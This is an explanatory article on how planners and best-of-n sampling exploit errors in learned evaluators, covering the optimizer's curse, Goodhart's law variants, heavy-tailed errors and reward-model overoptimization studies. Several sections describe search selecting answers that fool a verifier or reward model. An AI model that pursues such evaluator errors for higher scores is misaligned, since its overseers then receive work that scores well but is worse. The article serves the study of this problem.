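# How search exploits the errors of its own learned evaluator

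## Planning with a learned evaluator

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by comparing predicted futures. A chess program works through possible moves and replies before choosing a move, and a chatbot can draft several answers and show the user only the best one. Both need a score for each option. Nobody can write down an exact formula for a strong position or a good answer, so the score usually comes from a learned evaluator, which is a function that engineers have fitted to data.

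A learned evaluator overrates some options and underrates others. An option can score highest because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, so the chosen option's score exceeds its true value on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Sometimes the inflated score is the only harm, but in other cases the planner makes a worse choice than it would have made with less searching.

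### States, returns and values

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the position on a board or the joint angles and speeds of a robot. An action leads from one state to the next, and each step yields a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The return is the sum of the rewards from time t onward, with later rewards counting for less:

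Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, and it makes earlier rewards worth more. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return from following that policy from state s.

A chatbot's answer has no such stream of rewards, so a reward model takes the value function's place. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a reward model as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for the preferable response. The number may represent human preferences, or correctness in mathematics and programming, where people often call the model a verifier. Value functions, reward models and verifiers all score options during a search, and "evaluator" here means any of them. The true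 value of an option is what the evaluator is meant to estimate, such as the real return or the actual result of the game. Evaluator error is the score minus the true value, so a positive error means the option is overrated.

### Why the search stops early

Every search of this kind has four parts. A generator proposes candidates, which may be moves, plans or whole answers. A model predicts what each candidate would lead to. The evaluator scores the point where the prediction stops, and a selection rule uses the scores to make a choice. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as reversible access to the dynamics, meaning that the program can return to the same state and try something else, which the real world does not allow. The rules of chess are an exact model, while a neural network that predicts a robot's next camera image is an approximate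 one.

With an exact model and unlimited time, a chess program would need no evaluator, because it could play every line to the end and work backward from the results. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that there are 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He assumed about 30 legal moves per position, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for each move and reply, and a game of 40 such pairs. A machine that calculated one line per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

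Shannon's remedy was to stop the search after a few moves and score the position with a rough formula: nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, and one for a pawn, with small corrections for pawn structure and mobility. He also saw that the score would be wildly wrong if the search stopped halfway through an exchange of queens, when one side is a queen ahead for exactly one move. Later programs kept the scheme and replaced the formula with a trained network. The network in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, estimates the result of the game from any position on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

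Planners outside board games use the same construction. For a plan of H steps, the score adds the predicted rewards along the way to a learned value for the state where the plan ends:

score = r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r_H₋₁ + γᴴ V̂(s_H)

The evaluator, V̂, appears only in the last term, which estimates all the reward beyond the horizon. According to *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026), planners with learned models often look just three steps ahead. If rewards are steady and γ is 0.99, those three steps make up about 3% of the total, and the learned value supplies the other 97%.

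Dropping the last term has its own drawback. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) ran a planner on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using the true simulator and the true reward but counting reward only over the next 20 steps. Harder search lowered the return from 575 to 396. In most of the hard-search runs the robot fell over before the episode ended, and a 20-step sum doesn't include the effect of a fall that comes later.

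### One decision in a small tree

In a simple example game, the player to move has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program searches every move and reply and stops at the four resulting positions, the leaves of its search tree. The evaluator estimates the player's chance of winning from each leaf.

| Move | Reply | True chance of winning | Score with one leaf overrated |
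|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A | A2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | B1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | B2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The opponent will choose whichever reply is worse for the player, so each move is worth the lower of its two leaf scores. This is the minimax rule, which Shannon demonstrated on a tree of three moves with three replies each. If the evaluator scores all four leaves correctly, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.3, so the program plays A.

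Now suppose the evaluator scores leaf B2 at 0.8 instead of 0.3, while the other three scores remain correct. A is still worth 0.6, but B's value rises to 0.8, so the program plays B. The opponent replies with B2, which leaves the program with a 30% chance of winning instead of the 80% it estimated. Playing A would have given it a 60% chance.

The effect of an error depends as much on which leaf is misjudged as on the size of the error. If the evaluator had overrated A1 at 0.9, the program would have valued A at 0.7 instead of its true 0.6, but still played the right move. Overrating A2 or B1 would have changed neither the choice nor the estimate, because under minimax the other leaf on the same branch sets the value. A different backup rule, the formula that combines leaf scores into values higher in the tree, would propagate the same errors differently.

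### Forms of search

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest form of planning with a learned evaluator. A language model writes n complete answers to a prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the program returns the highest-scoring answer. The method needs no tree or prediction because each candidate is already finished. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of training on human judgements, describes it as a Monte Carlo search (a search by random sampling) in which the reward model only reranks what the language model produced. The language model is the reference policy, the source of candidates before any selection. The number n sets the search strength, which is how hard the procedure selects for high scores. A larger n makes a strong answer more likely to be among the candidates, but according to the review, it can also make it easier to find an answer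 that exploits the reward model's errors.

Exhaustive lookahead examines every line of play to a fixed depth, scores every leaf, and works back by minimax. Shannon called this the type A strategy. Search strength here means depth, and each extra level multiplies the number of leaves. With 30 moves per position, a search four moves deep (two for each side) has 810,000 leaves. When chance also affects what happens next, the tree must branch over possible outcomes as well as actions, so search time grows even faster with depth.

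Monte Carlo tree search spends its effort unevenly, going deep on promising lines and barely touching others. It grows the tree by repeated simulations from the current state. At each state s already in the tree, a simulation takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c √( log N(s) / N(s,a) )

where Q is the average result of that action so far, the N terms count visits, and c is a constant. The square root is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, which keeps it from settling too soon. When a simulation reaches a new state, the evaluator scores it, and the program adds that score to the running averages along the path. AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, ran 1,600 simulations for every move it played, by Moerland and colleagues' count.

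Model predictive control suits robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as motor torques. The controller compares sequences of actions over a short horizon, carries out only the first action of the chosen plan, observes the new state and plans again. One variant, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), simulates a few hundred noisy variations on a starting plan and averages them, weighting each in proportion to exp(score/λ). When the temperature λ is high, all the plans count about equally. As λ approaches zero, the average approaches the top-scoring plan and the method becomes best-of-n over plans, as Bakshi and Bose note. Replanning lets the controller correct some of its mistakes. In Zhang and Li's *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a planner steering a ball through a maze succeeded in 77% of episodes when it had to follow a single plan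 and in 91% when it could replan.

### Three ways for a plan to fail

A plan can go wrong because the model mispredicted its outcome, because the search never came across a good candidate, or because the evaluator gave a wrong score. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, proved a bound with a separate term for each. If J* is the expected return of the best possible policy and J that of a planner looking H steps ahead, then

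J* − J ≤ 2/(1 − γᴴ) · [ C(εₘ, H, γ) + εₚ/2 + γᴴ εᵥ ]

εₘ is an upper limit on the model's error at each step, and C is the loss this error causes as it accumulates over the horizon. εₚ measures how far the search falls short of the best plan, as scored by the search itself. εᵥ is the evaluator's largest error on any state. Looking further ahead reduces the effect of the evaluator's error but makes the planner depend more on the model. With γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying εᵥ is 198 for one step and about 19 for ten. The bound is a worst case, and nobody knows the largest error of a neural network over all the states it might receive. Developers can measure its average error on held-out data, but that average may not hold for the states a planner chooses among.

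*CriticJEPA* (2026) gives an example of a learned model failing during planning. Its planner adjusts a sequence of actions step by step to reduce the model's predicted distance to a goal. The error of the executed plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 adjustments. It was 22.8 after 30 adjustments but had risen to 23.4 after 90, even though the planner was still optimizing the predicted distance. The predicted cost equals the true cost minus the amount by which the model underestimates it, so an adjustment can lower the predicted cost either by improving the plan or by steering it towards states where the model's estimate is too low.

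A search can also miss good candidates when its model and value function are exact. Chang and colleagues consider a chain of states in which one of ten actions moves forward and the other nine lead to a dead end with zero value. A program that samples 1,000 random action sequences has a 63% chance of finding one that avoids the dead ends if the sequences are three steps long, but only about a one in ten million chance if they are ten steps long. The example is deliberately harsh. Always stepping to the state with the highest value would solve the chain, and practical planners draw many of their candidates from a trained policy instead of at random. Still, the example helps explain why these planners keep their horizons short.

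Telling these failures apart in a working system takes some effort, because the planner receives only one number per candidate, and errors in the model and the evaluator both affect its choice. Zhang and Li separated them by executing every candidate their planner had considered. The planner scored each plan by the distance, in a learned representation, between its predicted outcome and an image of the goal. In the maze task with a small search, at least one of the final candidates reached the goal in 130 of 144 episodes, but the top-scored candidate did so in only 81. The search was therefore at fault in 14 episodes and the scoring in 49.

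They then rescored the same candidates using the outcomes the plans had actually produced, which removed the model's predictions from the comparison. On a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means picking at random, the maze score fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of the error came from the model's predictions. In a second task, pushing a block into place, the score fell only from 0.58 to 0.53. Exact predictions would hardly have helped there, because the distance itself ranked the outcomes badly.

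From here on, the subject is that last failure, a wrong evaluator. It is easiest to study where the other causes are absent or under control, as in board games, whose rules are an exact model, best-of-n, which has nothing to predict, and robot experiments that plan on the true simulator. Bakshi and Bose ran a robot experiment of this kind with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They compared an evaluator trained on crowd-workers' preferences with a perfect one that used the true reward. Going from gentle to hard search raised the return from 884 to 980 with the perfect evaluator but lowered it from 480 to 262 with the learned one. The reference policy scored 412 without any search, so gentle search against the learned evaluator did better than no search, and hard search did worse. When stronger search lowers the true value because it selects for the evaluator's errors, the effect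 is called exploitation.

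## Why the highest-scored option is overrated

An evaluator can be right on average about every option and still overrate the one a planner chooses. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of competing projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The theorem doesn't depend on what the options are, so it also applies to game moves, robot plans and sampled answers.

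### The theorem and its proof

A planner compares n options. Option i has the true value vᵢ and receives the score Sᵢ. Assume that the scores are unbiased, which means that if the evaluator scored option i many times with fresh errors, the average would be vᵢ. Let w be the option with the highest score and b the option with the highest true value. Then the expected error in the winner's score is zero or more:

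E[S_w − v_w] ≥ 0

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that fits on one line:

S_w − v_w ≥ S_w − v_b ≥ S_b − v_b

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no option scores higher than w. The last expression is the error in b's score. Which option counts as b depends only on the true values, so the error in b's score averages zero. The winner's error is never smaller than b's, so its average is at least zero, and it is above zero whenever some other option has a chance of outscoring b.

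The proof works for error distributions of any shape and spread, and the errors don't have to be independent. But calculating the size of the overestimation requires assuming a specific distribution. Smith and Winkler took options that were all worth exactly 0 and gave their scores independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score averaged 0.85 with three options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten.

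Options of equal value are the worst case. When the true values lie further apart, errors change the winner less often, and an option that wins almost every time has an almost unbiased winning score. Smith and Winkler's second example had three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ. A simulation error made the published overestimates too low (0.22 for Δ = 1, for instance), and the authors replaced them a year later in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007):

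| Gap Δ between true values | Average overestimation | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Auctions produce a closely related effect, the winner's curse, which three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield described in 1971. An offshore oil field is worth roughly the same to every company that bids for it, but each company makes its own estimate of the oil. The company that overestimates the most tends to bid the highest, and so it overpays. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less than their own estimates. A planner instead has one evaluator scoring many options. Subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't improve its choice, because the same option would still rank highest.

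### Errors that all candidates share

An evaluator's errors can change which candidate the search chooses only if they differ between candidates. If a chess evaluator overrates every position by 0.1, the program plays the same moves it would have played without the error, and only its estimate of its winning chances is wrong.

Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two options of equal value, each with a score that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the winning score is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the two errors always agree, the winning score is too high half the time and too low the other half, so its average error is zero. If they always disagree, one option's score is always too high, and the planner always picks that option. Smith and Winkler expected that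 errors would usually be positively correlated in practice. Rival plans for developing an oil field, for example, often rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there.

If the errors are normal and every pair has correlation ρ, the shared part cancels out of the comparison, and overestimation among equally good options is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 cuts the overestimation for ten options from 1.54 to 0.77 standard deviations. The shared error still matters when the planner compares a score with something outside the set of candidates, as a chess program does when it decides whether to resign.

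### Larger searches that overestimate more and choose better

So far the true values have been fixed. In a real search, a planner that looks at more candidates may also find a better one. Suppose each candidate's true value and error come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Candidates n | Expected score of the choice | Expected true value of the choice | Expected best true value among the n |
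|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 |

The last column is the average maximum of n standard normal draws. A score is the sum of a true value and an error, each a standard normal draw, so its standard deviation is √2 and the expected top score is √2 times the last column. Because true value and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of any given score on average, so an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The scores are still unbiased, since options with a true value of 2 score 2 on average. But mediocre options far outnumber excellent ones, and some mediocre ones score 4 by luck.

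If true values have variance σᵥ² and errors have variance σₑ², the fraction of a high score that reflects true value is

h² = σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²)

The remaining 1 − h² is overestimation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this split for loops in which a language model proposes several changes, measures each one and adopts the one with the best result. The formula for the real gain is the breeder's equation from genetics, which predicts how much of the selected parents' superiority their offspring will inherit.

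Increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 256 raises the overestimation from 0.73 to 2.00 and raises the true value of the chosen option by the same amount. More search is better here, as long as nobody treats the score as the option's true value. Gelman (2026) makes this point about decision trees in *The optimizer's curse*. An analyst who picks the option with the higher estimate at each branch may be deciding as well as the evidence allows, but will overestimate the value of the whole tree by adding up the estimates of the chosen options.

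*Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, compares several definitions of the winner's curse. One is the overestimation measured here, the winning score minus the winner's own true value. Another is the winning score minus the value of the truly best option. The two differ by the regret, which is the value lost by choosing w instead of b:

S_w − v_w = (S_w − v_b) + (v_b − v_w)

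With 256 candidates, the overestimation is 2.00, of which 1.17 comes from the first bracket and 0.83 from regret. With four candidates, regret is only 0.30. Regret grows with search in this example because the best available candidate improves faster than the chosen one, although both improve. Neither an inflated score nor a large regret is evidence of exploitation, which requires the true value of the choice to fall.

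### When a larger search chooses worse

A small change to the example produces such a fall. A planner has one familiar option, worth 1, which the evaluator scores at exactly 1. It also considers k unfamiliar options, all worth 0, whose scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the familiar option only if every unfamiliar one scores below 1. Each does so with probability 0.84, so the planner makes the right choice with probability 0.84ᵏ. Any other choice is worth 0, so 0.84ᵏ is also the expected true value of the planner's choice.

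| Unfamiliar options k | Expected score of the choice | Expected true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.78 | 0.06 |

Each extra option makes the planner's actual results worse on average and its predicted results better, even though every score is unbiased and every error is normally distributed. This happens because the planner treats all scores as equally reliable when some are less reliable than others. An unfamiliar option with a true value of 0 can score 1.5 through error alone, and the planner will then choose it over an option correctly scored at 1.

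This can happen even when the planner doesn't know the exact value of any option. Suppose 100 options are worth 1 and their errors have a standard deviation of 1, while another 100 are worth 0 and their errors have a standard deviation of 2. The top score averages 3.5 in the first group and 5.0 in the second, so a planner that examines all 200 will usually pick an option worth 0. If it examined only one option from each group, it would choose correctly two times out of three. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for the same point, that selection can predictably pick the wrong option if reliability varies enough between options.

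In Murphy's example, a reinforcement learning program can end the episode at once for a reward of 0, or move to a second state that offers many actions, each with an average reward of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. After the program tries ten of those actions once each, the highest reward it has seen is about 1.44 on average, so the second state looks much better than stopping.

Even a single candidate can mislead a planner that compares it with a fixed standard. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a change that makes a system worse by e, where the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. A self-improvement loop adopts the change if it measures as an improvement, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53e on average, so a loss of e looks like a gain of about 0.5e.

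Unequal reliability doesn't always do this much damage. Suppose the true values of the unfamiliar options also varied, with a standard deviation of 1 around 0, while the familiar option was still worth exactly 1. The expected true value of the planner's choice would then be 0.98 with one unfamiliar option, 0.99 with four and 1.26 with sixteen. The planner would do slightly worse than the familiar option with one or four, but better with sixteen, because some unfamiliar options really are better than the familiar one. The severe loss in the table occurs only when the options with noisy scores have little real value. A planner could avoid much of that loss by discounting unreliable scores before comparing them, as Smith and Winkler recommend.

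### Heavy-tailed errors

Exploitation can also occur when every candidate's error has the same distribution, if that distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If that chance is proportional to 1/x², an error above 9 is only 1.23 times as likely as one above 10. If the errors are normal instead, an error above 9 standard deviations is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10.

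In a simple case, half of all candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The planner picks at random among the candidates that score at least t, and raising t makes the search stronger. The table compares standard normal errors in the score with heavy-tailed errors. The heavy-tailed errors are negative as often as positive, and they exceed x with probability 1/(2x²) for x of 1 or more.

| Threshold t | Good candidates among those accepted, normal errors | Good candidates among those accepted, heavy-tailed errors |
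|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 61% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |

To score 10, a good candidate with a true value of 1 needs an error of 9, and a bad one with a true value of 0 needs an error of 10. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 9 is much more likely than an error of 10, so nearly all the accepted candidates are good. If errors are heavy-tailed, the two are about equally likely, and the accepted candidates become almost a random sample, half good and half bad.

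Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Let V be the true value and X the error, and assume the following:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. Formally, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 for two independent errors, which means that when their sum is huge, one of them is almost certainly huge by itself.
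- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, tᵖ P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0.

Then E[V | X + V ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t grows, so in the limit, selecting for high scores gives the same expected value as not selecting at all. In the proof, there are three ways a candidate can reach a very high score: an exceptional true value, an exceptional error, or a fairly high value combined with a fairly high error. The third assumption makes the first way much rarer than the second, and the second assumption makes the combination unlikely too. Most candidates with very high scores therefore have ordinary true values and enormous errors. The error distribution is so flat at that distance that a somewhat better candidate is barely more likely to reach such a score.

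A companion theorem covers light-tailed errors. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t increases, as it does when the error X is normal, and the true value V is independent of X with a finite mean and no upper limit, then E[V | X + V > t] grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also found that the outcome depends on the tail. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value's, score and true value are negatively correlated among the top scores, as in the right-hand column of the table.

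Both of Kwa and colleagues' theorems assume that the error is independent of the true value, and light tails offer much less protection without that assumption. They give a counterexample in which V has a standard normal distribution. The evaluator makes a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and scores all other options exactly. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. But a score of 10 almost always belongs to a mediocre option with a large error, because errors that large are far more common than true values near 10. Kwa and colleagues say the expected true value approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. It should approach 1, because the mis-scored options with V closest to 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score, but their conclusion that the expected true value stops growing still holds.

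Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails. Two open models each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed, except for an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. A direct search for token sequences with extreme scores raised the reward only from an average of 0.33 to 2.24. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. Still, heavy tails are probably not the main reason why optimizing against reward models of this kind has made answers worse in other experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the errors are not independent of quality, since answers with large errors may have features that raise the score and lower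 the quality.

### Scores that stop tracking value

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes two ways that selection alone can separate a score from the value it stands for. One is regressional Goodhart, or selection for noise. The score equals the true value plus a random error, so a high score usually includes a positive error, and the true value is predictably lower than the score. This happens with any inexact measure. It is the only effect in the example with 4, 16 and 256 candidates, where the chosen option still improved as the number of candidates grew.

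Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches options unlike those from which the evaluator learned how score relates to value. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. The evaluator may have learned a simplified relationship that was accurate enough for ordinary options, such as a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit.

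The first cause can operate without random error. Suppose the true value of an option is x − x²/4, where x is some measurable feature, and all the training examples had x between 0 and 0.5. An evaluator that scores every option at x is off by less than 0.07 on those examples. A planner that maximizes this score will choose the largest x it can find. If the search reaches x = 1, the true value of the choice is 0.75. The true value peaks at 1 when x = 2, then falls to 0 at x = 4 and −3 at x = 6, while the score keeps rising.

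In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. They argue that Bayesian statistics can correct for regressional Goodhart if the size of the noise is known, but that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as the search gets stronger.

A model may pass ordinary testing and still overrate the option it scores highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a linear model predicts a treatment's effect from its intensity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The historical data come from randomly assigned treatments, and the model is accurate on average. It predicts the best outcome at the highest intensity, where the actual outcome is zero. Analysts who tested the model on held-out data would still find it accurate, because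 the held-out cases are spread evenly over the scale, while the optimizer picks a single point at the end of it.

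## Choosing the best of n answers with a reward model

Best-of-n is a search one level deep, and it makes no predictions that could be wrong. A larger sample can't make the best available answer worse, so if the returned answers get worse on average as n grows, the cause must be errors in the reward model.

### How far selection moves the answers

Researchers compare best-of-n with other ways of optimizing against a reward model by measuring how far each moves the answers from the reference policy, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the search returns answer y with probability π(y) and the reference policy produces it with probability π_ref(y), KL is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers the search returns. It is zero if selection leaves the probabilities of the answers unchanged.

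For best-of-n, KL depends only on n. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score lower. The rank of a single answer from the reference policy is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n independent answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its rank has density n uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the ratio π/π_ref. For the best of n, log u averages −1/n, and therefore

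KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL (natural logarithms) | √KL | Chance of outscoring a fresh answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | over 99.99% |

The last column is n/(n + 1), the chance that the chosen answer scores higher than a new one from the reference policy. Neither formula measures quality, so an evaluator that ranked answers alphabetically would move the distribution as far as a good one.

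The derivation assumes that scores never tie and that the same answer never comes up twice. Many papers used the formula as if it always held, until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that for a language model it is only an upper bound. The true KL is lower by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference policy's most likely answer. With n = 1,000 and δ at one in a billion, the gap is at most 0.002. δ is probably that small for long answers, but not for one-word answers. In the paper's example, the reference policy gives one of two answers with equal probability. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the higher-scoring one almost every time, and the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing.

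### Where more samples stopped helping

Choosing among answers with a reward model is easy to test on school mathematics, because anyone can check whether the final number is right. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer, then trained a verifier of the same size to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. On new problems, choosing the solution that the verifier scored highest helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

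Accuracy rose with the number of samples up to 400 and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They also found that using a small verifier to judge a large model's solutions worked much better than the reverse, and they suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics. Choosing the final answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions improved accuracy. The best number of solutions to include was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200. With voting, a badly overrated solution can win only if other highly ranked solutions reach the same answer.

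Most questions have no answer key, and collecting enough human judgements to trace the whole curve would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. Its score counted as the true value. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of those comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n against each proxy and recorded the gold score of the chosen answers. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score over the reference policy followed

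R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, and returns to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the KL. KL grows only with the logarithm of n, so the decline is slow. If the peak came at n = 100, the gain would not disappear until n reached about five million. The researchers had chosen this formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted runs with n up to 60,000.

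Larger proxies had a smaller β, and their gold scores peaked later and higher. More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced the later decline, though α and β varied less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but making four passes over the same data did not. A larger language model gained less from the search than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

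The smooth curve is an average over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a proxy with 12 million parameters was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an explanation of potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is also sometimes wrong, and Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

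"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also argues that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, and attributes most of the β term to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn from typical answers that longer ones are better, and then favour answers that are far too long.

KL distances are not comparable between methods. When Gao and colleagues trained the language model against the proxies with reinforcement learning, it used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and the results fit a different curve, d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, fit about as well, so the rise and fall in performance is better established than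 the exact formula.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) explain the rise and add the effect of training data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They assume that the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that no policy with KL divergence K from the reference can gain more than σ√(2K), whatever its evaluator. Best-of-n with a perfect evaluator comes close to that limit. For n = 256 and σ = 1, it gains 2.83 on average, and the limit is 3.02.

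The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and because the theory treats the answers' values as independent, nothing can be learned from them about any other answer. If a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). If log M alone mattered, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise this limit by only about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues tested the combined law, in which the gain grows as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The close fit is a little surprising, because real reward models generalize from one answer to another and the theory allows for this only through p. The theory also predicts a ceiling on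 the gain but no decline, and whether the gain declines depends on where the evaluator's errors are.

### How rare errors come to dominate

In a simple example, most answers have true values spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the evaluator scores them exactly. But one answer in 10,000 is worthless and gets a score of 1.

| n | Chance that the sample includes a worthless answer | Expected true value of the choice |
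|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.33 |

This evaluator would look almost perfect in ordinary testing, because its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers, ε, is 0.01. Best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the average error among chosen answers is at most ε√n. This limit rises from 0.1 at n = 100 to 1, the whole range of the scores, at n = 10,000.

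Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, built a general theory on this kind of argument. They assume that true rewards and scores lie between 0 and a maximum R, and that the evaluator has root-mean-square error ε on answers from the reference policy. They compare the search with some better policy π*, which the reference policy must cover, meaning that it must write π*'s answers often enough for a search to find them. Their coverage coefficient C is the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over answers from π*. If π* is the reference policy restricted to its best 5% of answers, C is 20. Up to constant factors, the shortfall of best-of-n against π* is then at most

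R · C · log(R/ε)/n + ε√n

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as π*'s. The second term grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated answer. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the shortfall provably grows like ε√n, apart from logarithmic factors. At the best n, the guaranteed bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3) as the evaluator improves, and in some cases no choice of n does better. The best possible bound for any method is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the two bounds are 0.046 and 0.01.

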